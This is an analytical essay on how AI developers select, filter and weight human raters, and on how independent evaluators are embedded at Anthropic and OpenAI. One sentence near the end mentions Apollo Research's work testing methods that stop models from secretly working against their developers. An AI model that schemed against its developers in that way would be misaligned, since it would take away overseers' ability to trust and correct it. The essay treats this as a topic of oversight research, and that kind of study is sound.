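Repeated items look like a neutral check because they compare each rater only with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make such checks before they combine anyone's ratings. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in the PRISM dataset, where people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

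The researchers used a text-similarity program to find similar prompts scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper's main table gives 136 of 683 pairs (20%), but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

Neither PRISM figure measures inconsistency well, because the researchers matched prompts and not responses, and a rater can consistently give different scores to different answers to the same question. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses.

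The researchers then narrowed these pairs to the 44 with the same prompt, response and model. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real preference to report. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot depending on what they happen to notice. For example, one rater scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases suggested confusion or inattention, and one suggested a real but unsettled opinion. These classifications relied on the researchers' judgment. The 44 cases also don't show how common such behaviour is, because they were selected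 from pairs with large differences.

No rater in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared raters' scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores for these differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but raters scored it more than 15 points below the milder one in 7.9% of cases.

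Some of these differences may be reasonable responses to the wording. The two reactor prompts had average scores of 80 and 65, so raters as a group found the first one worse, although the researchers considered them equivalent.

### Why the consistency filter favours strict raters

To see what happens when inconsistent raters are left out, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

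inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores.

A value near 0 means the rater gave similar scores to everything in the theme. A value of 1 means the scores varied as much as a random sample of that rater's scores.

On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

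The paper's abstract presents the 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings after filtering, but it is the gap between the two halves of the raters. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. To reach verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five and counted an average prompt as harmful if most panel members scored it above 50. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the headline 18.6%. Dropping half the raters at random would also change some close verdicts.

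Screening raters for self-consistency also selects for a viewpoint. A developer who keeps the more consistent raters gets a panel that finds more content harmful, even though nobody has compared the raters' opinions.

Carelessness may explain part of this pattern. People who answer at random average about 50, so if careful raters average more than that, careless ones will look lenient, and removing them would correct an error. But the measure may also favour people who judge by topic over people who judge by severity. Suppose the themes of weapons and privacy each contain mild and severe requests. A rater who gives mild requests 10 and severe ones 90 in both themes has an inconsistency of about 1, the same as someone answering at random, because the scores vary as much within each theme as they do overall. A rater who gives every weapons request 90 and every privacy request 10 has an inconsistency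 of 0, despite ignoring severity.

Ghafouri and colleagues give several reasons for filtering anyway. A rating with no preference behind it carries no information about anyone's values, yet counting it equally gives it as much influence as a considered judgment. Inconsistent raters also lean towards leniency, so adding more of them doesn't cancel out their errors, and mistakes about harm can be especially serious in safety work. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency, so the filter does not simply remove an identifiable group. This suggests that filtering would not greatly change a panel's demographic balance, but it could still narrow the panel's range of opinion, because inconsistency is strongly correlated with the harm scores themselves.

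The researchers acknowledge that removing raters can discard useful ratings and that nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency improves reward models. They also suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight, or rewriting questions whose answers depend on the wording. Consistency checks can't detect a rater who interprets the question differently but consistently, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

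One recommendation for routine work is to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In the example given, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project in which each person rates 2,000 items. For someone who rates only 100 items, 15 repeats would add 15% to the cost.

Even with twenty repeated items, a developer will misjudge some raters. On yes/no items, someone who guesses will repeat their earlier answer half the time. If the developer requires 14 matches out of 20, about 6% of guessers will pass, and about 9% of raters who normally repeat their answers 80% of the time will fail. Many in this second group may be attentive but undecided about close cases. The developer can reduce this risk by using clear-cut repeats to find careless raters and contested repeats only to learn how settled raters' opinions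 are.

### Weighting raters by how stable their deviations are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose measuring the reliability of Community Notes raters in a way that accounts for each rater's usual leaning, instead of counting how often the rater matches a note's final status. Their method first predicts each rating with the platform's existing formula, μ + h(u) + i(n) + f(u) · g(n), where h(u) is the rater's general leniency, i(n) is the note's general helpfulness and f(u) · g(n) is the fit between the note and the rater's viewpoint. It then calculates σ² for each rater, the average squared difference between their actual and predicted ratings. Finally, it fits the formula again, giving each rater a weight of 1/σ².

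Suppose that μ is 0.2 and h(u) is 0 for two raters. The first is a steady dissenter with a position f(u) of 1, and the second is an erratic conformist with a position of 0. Each rates four notes, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful:

| i(n) | g(n) | Final status | Dissenter: predicted | Dissenter: actual | Conformist: predicted | Conformist: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | Helpful | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
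| 0.5 | −0.5 | Helpful | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.8 | Not Helpful | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.7 | Not Helpful | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The conformist matches the final status three times out of four, enough to pass the platform's current threshold of 0.66, while the dissenter never matches it. But the dissenter's ratings are closer to the predictions, with a σ² of 0.025 compared with the conformist's 0.17, so the dissenter gets a weight of 40 and the conformist gets 6. The extra weight doesn't let the dissenter vote down the other side's notes just by rating them low, because the formula already predicts those low ratings.

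The researchers tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, using the preceding six months to start the estimates. Each week, they compared how well the method and the existing formula predicted the following week's ratings. The method's mean absolute error was 5.73% lower on average, and its median was 27.99% lower. The much larger drop in the median suggests that typical predictions improved substantially while large errors remained. The test does not show whether the program selected more accurate notes.

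The method can also give a careless rater a high weight because their ratings are predictable. Suppose a careless person marks all four notes in the table as helpful. The program can explain most of this with a high h(u) of about 0.63, which leaves a σ² of 0.08 and a weight of 13, more than twice the conformist's. And if the dissenter rates a fifth note from the other side as helpful when the prediction was 0.1, their weight falls from 40 to 5.5, assuming that the other estimates stay the same. Yet a helpful rating for a good note from the other side is just the kind of evidence that Community Notes needs.

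Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their weights give more precise estimates of helpfulness than any other rater weights in the same formula. Their proof assumes that everyone reports honestly. They expect the method to reduce the pressure to conform, but leave its effect on behaviour an open question. If raters knew the rule, they could gain influence by always rating the way their own side does.

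### Paying raters for informative answers

A developer can also discourage careless work by changing how it pays raters. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with peer prediction, a method for paying people to report honestly when nobody knows the correct answer. The developer uses one rater's answer to predict another's and pays the first rater according to how good the prediction was.

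Suppose that if one rater finds a chatbot reply unsafe, there is a 40% chance that a second rater will too. If the first rater finds it safe, the chance is 10%. Depending on what the first rater reports, the operator predicts a probability q of 0.4 or 0.1 that the second will say "unsafe", and pays

payment = 1 − (x − q)²,

where x is 1 if the second rater says "unsafe" and 0 otherwise. A rater who finds the reply unsafe can expect 0.76 for saying so and 0.67 for saying "safe". If the operator simply paid for matching answers, this rater would have a 40% chance of payment for honesty and 60% for lying. Peer prediction can therefore make it worthwhile to report a minority view.

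*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) identifies two main obstacles to using the method. The operator has to know the probabilities beforehand, and raters may earn as much or more by coordinating on an uninformative answer. In the example, each rater earns 0.99 if everyone always says "safe", but an average of 0.89 if everyone is honest. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which people did not always tell the truth under peer prediction.

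Careless raters may also earn almost as much as honest ones. In the example, about 14% of honest answers are "unsafe". If everyone else is honest, someone who always clicks "safe" would earn about 1.5% less than an honest rater and would save the effort of reading.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the operator to know the probabilities. Raters give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and the rest rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

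answer score = log(actual share / typical predicted share).

If 30% of raters call a joke offensive but raters typically predicted 20%, those who called it offensive score log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and those who called it harmless score log(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The idea is that people treat their own reaction as evidence about others, so raters who find the joke offensive expect that answer to be more common than other raters do. However, if the typical prediction had been 40%, the same minority would have scored −0.29. An operator who removed low scorers could therefore remove honest dissenters.

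*Buying Private Data without Verification* describes the truth serum as working even if raters start with different beliefs about how opinions are distributed. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) instead lists it as a method for raters who start with the same beliefs, though the operator need not know what those beliefs are. The assumption of shared beliefs is doubtful for a panel whose members come from very different communities.

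Researchers disagree about how restrictive such assumptions are. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) rejects the earlier methods' assumption that people who observe the same thing end up with the same beliefs. It assumes instead that people start with the same beliefs and change them in a way that reflects what they observed, which it considers realistic in many settings. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical. It notes that most of these methods assume shared initial beliefs, much as peer prediction does, and considers peer prediction's assumptions unlikely to hold in most real applications.

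### Grouping raters who agree with each other

A dissenter may disagree with most raters but agree with a few, while someone who clicks at random should agree with other raters no more often than chance. Grouping raters by mutual agreement can help a developer distinguish the two. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, used such groups to train models on 40 datasets about sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages.

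The researchers calculated how often each pair of raters agreed on the items both labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A standard clustering program then grouped raters who had high agreement. It normally formed three groups, matching the smallest number of raters per item. The researchers combined the labels within each group, trained models to predict each group's labels, and took a majority vote of the predictions. The method needs no demographic information about the raters, only anonymous IDs.

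Grouping was possible on the 15 datasets that had more raters than groups. With one model per group, the final predictions beat a model trained on majority labels on 11 of these datasets. They also beat using one model per rater on 11, partly because some raters had labelled too few items to train a good model. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, which 11 people had labelled, macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) was 51.4 with groups, 23.5 with majority labels and 24.0 with individual models.

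These results don't show that minority views survived, because the researchers scored all the models against the original majority labels. A minority group can also lose the final vote. Grouping doesn't remove careless raters by itself, because the program has to put everyone in some group, and people who share a lazy habit may be grouped together. A developer could use the groups to decide whom to investigate. Someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with several others deserves more benefit of the doubt than someone who agrees with no one.

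*NUTMEG* (2025) tests a statistical model that makes a similar distinction between systematic disagreement and careless answers. In simulations, the model generally separated the two well, but it overestimated disagreement when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot. It also performed worse when too few minority raters had labelled an item. A lone dissenter is therefore hard to distinguish from a careless rater using only the labels.

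### Comparing results with and without the removed raters

Before removing a rater, a developer can check whether doing so would change the result. Ren, Ortega and colleagues (2023) did this in *VEATIC*, a dataset in which 192 people tracked the emotions of characters in 124 video clips. They correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and only one person fell below their cutoff of 0.2. The average ratings with and without this person correlated at 0.999, so the researchers kept the person's ratings in case they represented an important alternative view.

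This decision was sensible, but it was easy because each clip had about 60 raters on average, so one person could hardly change the result. A high correlation can also hide a change that matters. If removing a group of raters raised every average harm score by seven points, the correlation between the old and new averages would still be exactly 1, but a prompt that had averaged 45 would rise to 52, above a cutoff of 50.

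A more useful test would compare the results the developer plans to use before and after removing raters, such as the share of responses judged unsafe, the number of changed verdicts and the ranking of models. The developer should report contested items separately, because many easy items can hide changes in the contested ones. The developer should also repeatedly remove the same number of raters at random to see how much the results change by chance. The developer can't run these checks on people who failed an admission test, because they left no labels.

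If removing the suspected raters barely changes the results, the developer has little reason to remove anyone whose carelessness is in doubt. If it changes the results more than removing raters at random does, the comparison doesn't show which set of results is right, because removing either careless raters or dissenters can have this effect. The developer then has to examine the removed raters individually, using evidence such as failed gold questions or nonsensical written reasons. Where that evidence is weak, the developer can publish both sets of results.

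## How can an evaluation panel be kept independent?

An evaluation panel, which judges a model's quality or safety, can be independent in three ways. It is independent of the reference labels if nobody's place on the panel, or weight in the result, depends on matching those labels. Its members are independent of one another if each judges without knowing what the others think, and if their mistakes have no common source, such as the same training session. The panel is independent of the model's developer if the developer doesn't choose, pay or dismiss the members and can't decide what they publish.

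A panel can be independent in one way but not in others. For example, a charity might recruit and pay the raters with no say from the developer, but admit them using a test based on the developer's old labels. Those raters will tend to repeat the mistakes in the labels, even though nobody pressures them.

### Building a rating panel

To avoid selecting raters by agreement, an organiser can recruit them as survey researchers do, by naming a population, such as adults in the United Kingdom or nurses who use chatbots at work, and sampling from it. Survey researchers sample at random where possible, and otherwise use quotas for traits such as age and region. Readers can then compare the panel with the population. But quotas balance only the traits the organiser thought of. A panel can match the census on age, sex and ethnicity and still contain few people who distrust AI, because such people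 are less likely to sign up. The organiser still has to catch careless raters, for example with clear-cut gold questions.

A developer can keep its team of screened raters and add a second, held-out panel that nobody has screened for agreement, then have both groups judge the same responses. The groups have to be fairly large. If 30% of unscreened raters and 18% of screened raters find a joke offensive, the developer needs about 195 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference on that one joke at the usual 5% significance level. Using many contested items reduces the number of raters needed, but only partly, because someone who objects to one such joke will often object to the next.

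Raters should record a first judgment before they see anyone else's, including a model's. Suppose 25 people judge a yes/no item in turn, and each of them would be right 70% of the time alone. If they vote blind, the majority is wrong on about 2% of items. Now suppose that everyone sees the votes so far and goes along with an answer once it leads by two. The panel then gets the item wrong whenever the wrong answer is the first to gain that lead, which has a probability of

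0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.16.

The panel is wrong about nine times as often, and its votes look nearly unanimous. Raters can still discuss an item after giving their first answers, as long as the organiser keeps both the first and the revised answers.

Blind voting doesn't help with mistakes that raters bring with them. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n raters is only as precise as the average of

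n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With ρ = 0.1, a panel of 100 is worth about nine independent raters, and a panel of 1,000 is worth about ten. Once a panel is large, recruiting people with different backgrounds and training does more for its accuracy than recruiting more people of the same kind.

Members who stay for years may learn what the organiser expects and come to depend on the income. Replacing a quarter of the panel in each round limits this. It also lets the organiser compare newcomers with continuing members. If newcomers rate the same responses lower, a drop in the average may come from the change in panel and not from the model. Newcomers have to come from the original population, because using the old panel's ratings to choose them would be another round of screening. Rotation also removes experienced raters, which matters more when raters apply a complicated policy than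 when they report their own opinions.

The organiser should publish each person's ratings under an anonymous ID, along with the number of people it rejected or removed, so that readers can work out how much the missing people could have mattered. In the earlier example of a 31-item admission test, 835 of 1,000 applicants passed, and 148 of these (18%) belonged to a group that saw certain items differently. The share of all applicants with the group's view must therefore lie between 14.8%, if none of the 165 rejected applicants shared it, and 31.3%, if all of them did. The true share in the example was 30%. Without the number of rejections, readers would see only the 18%. Publication carries some risk to privacy, since a rater's age, ethnicity and region may together be enough to identify them.

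### PRISM and jury learning

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* without requiring anyone to match a reference label. They recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants, seeking samples that resembled the census in the United Kingdom and the United States and adding smaller samples from elsewhere. Participants completed a survey about themselves and their values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. Other researchers can link each score to the person's survey answers.

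The organisers' choices still affect the result. They worked in English and with people who had already joined an online platform. The two large national samples tilt a simple average over all participants towards British and American opinion, so users of the data have to decide how to weight it. Participants also chose much of what they talked about. This shows what different people want from a chatbot, but it makes their scores harder to compare because two people seldom judged the same response.

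In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) train a model on individual ratings to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. A user then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The program draws raters who match this description, predicts their votes, repeats the draw many times and reports the typical verdict. Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. The moderators chose more diverse juries than the dataset would have supplied, and this changed 14% of the verdicts.

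Jury learning makes the panel's composition visible, but someone still has to choose it. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men find a comment offensive. A jury of six women and six men would cast 4.8 votes against it on average, and a jury of ten women and two men would cast 6.4, a majority. A developer can try several juries and pick the one with the most convenient verdicts, so it should publish the composition before seeing any results. The jurors' votes are also predicted from a dataset of past raters, so a jury can't include people whom an earlier test kept out of that dataset, and the predictions for a small group may rest on only a few raters.

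### What happened in Gujarat when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Neither design deals with pressure from the company under review. The best experimental evidence on such pressure comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to commission a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants there, run with the environmental regulator.

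About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year, they also tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants in the new system also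 reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations.

Because the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks.

### How far these results apply to AI

Assigning evaluators at random prevents a developer from shopping for a favorable one. Suppose five firms could assess an unsafe model, and each independently has a 20% chance of giving it a clean report. A developer that can get reports from all five and publish the one it prefers has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.8⁵). With one firm assigned at random, the chance is 20%.

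Random assignment would do less to reduce errors that evaluators share with the developer. Many auditors in Gujarat evidently reported readings they had reason to know were false, and the reform gave them an incentive to stop. But an AI evaluator who sincerely shares the developer's view of what counts as harm will write the same report whoever pays. If every evaluator in the pool qualified by matching the developer's past judgments, random assignment only selects among like-minded evaluators.

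Back-checks also require something that can be measured again, as when an engineer puts a second probe into a chimney. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the nearest equivalent for AI, in which outsiders rerun a developer's tests. They may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. Even then, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. On a contested question, such as whether a response is offensive, a second panel would be a useful check only if the organiser recruited it separately from the first.

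Gujarat also had a regulator that could impose the rules and enough auditors to assign. But the Forum reports that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely.

### Proposals and laws

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential information. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for favourable ones. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A new non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would have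 final approval of its standards.

Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models. They stand to gain if auditing grows, although the proposed rules would also restrict them.

The Frontier Model Forum lets developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Some assessors check the developer's own tests, while others use their own methods. Assessors who check existing tests can find a faulty score or a gap in coverage, but they start from the developer's idea of what to measure. Those who use their own methods are more likely to find an error in the developer's overall approach.

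The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if a model is similar to, or safer than, one already known to be safe enough, or if they search early, such as through a public call lasting 20 working days, and find no qualified evaluator. Because the developer appoints the evaluators, it is the first to judge who is qualified.

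California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an evaluator, so they still choose, pay and dismiss any evaluators they use.

The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its new arrangements partly as a follow-up to the accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI making the same connection.

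### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch models during training and talk to staff.

The main dispute was over publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Yet in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

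The agreements that followed differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
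| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; extra rules cover what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

The details on Anthropic come from a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The details on OpenAI come from the evaluators, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

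Anthropic and OpenAI chose these organisations themselves. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable things to screen for, but the company under review does the screening. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

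Evaluators differ in whether they take payment from the AI company. Transluce takes none from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and lends equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

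On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions include that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition on other business, since it has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients. Goodfire, one of four organisations OpenAI has engaged (the others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce), is also a doubtful case. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the work looks much like contracting.

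A developer that controls an evaluator's future work or access has power over it, even without a formal right to dismiss it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 after the six-week pilot, but they have not settled the details. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. Both evaluators could therefore lose these opportunities if they displease the developer, as raters can when further work depends on agreement. A trial period can also test competence and discretion, and none of these sources reports that either company has used renewal decisions to punish criticism.

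Critics point out that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo Research interviews and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but the assessors' own announcements confirm much of what the article describes. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

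Access to employees is only useful if they speak freely. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

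### Secrecy, security and a shortage of evaluators

The evidence that an evaluator needs is often what a developer most wants to keep secret. In November 2026, METR published a review of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the review found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence they know is missing from the published review.

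Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also noted that this review was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. His argument is reasonable for technical methods, but it would be much weaker for the information discussed above, such as how many raters a developer rejected, because a competitor could do little with it.

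One compromise is to show the full evidence to a smaller audience. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI board committee, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should also receive full reports in some cases. A regulator would be a better check than a board committee, because the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

Each outside organisation with deep access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce will at OpenAI, reduces the risk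 of leaks but makes the evaluators depend on the developer for their tools.

Rules that protect independence can make the shortage of evaluators worse. The open letter asks each company to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. If four developers each embedded two, and no organisation could serve more than one developer, the industry would need eight organisations. Developers have discussed preventing evaluators from working at two companies at once, for fear that they would carry secrets between them. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such limits don't have to apply to whole organisations. Cooling-off periods also exclude people who have just left a developer and may know its systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors for skills they lack.

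Past cooperation can also make an evaluator less independent. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on testing the company's methods for preventing models from secretly working against their developers. That experience makes it well qualified to judge how these methods perform now, but it may also have come to share some of OpenAI's assumptions about what to look for. A second evaluator that took no part in the earlier work could help check whether it has.

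The shortage applies to people who can assess training runs and safeguards. Members of the public can judge tone, offence or political balance, and a survey organisation can recruit them without the developer knowing who they are, so the shortage is not a good reason to let developers pick these raters.
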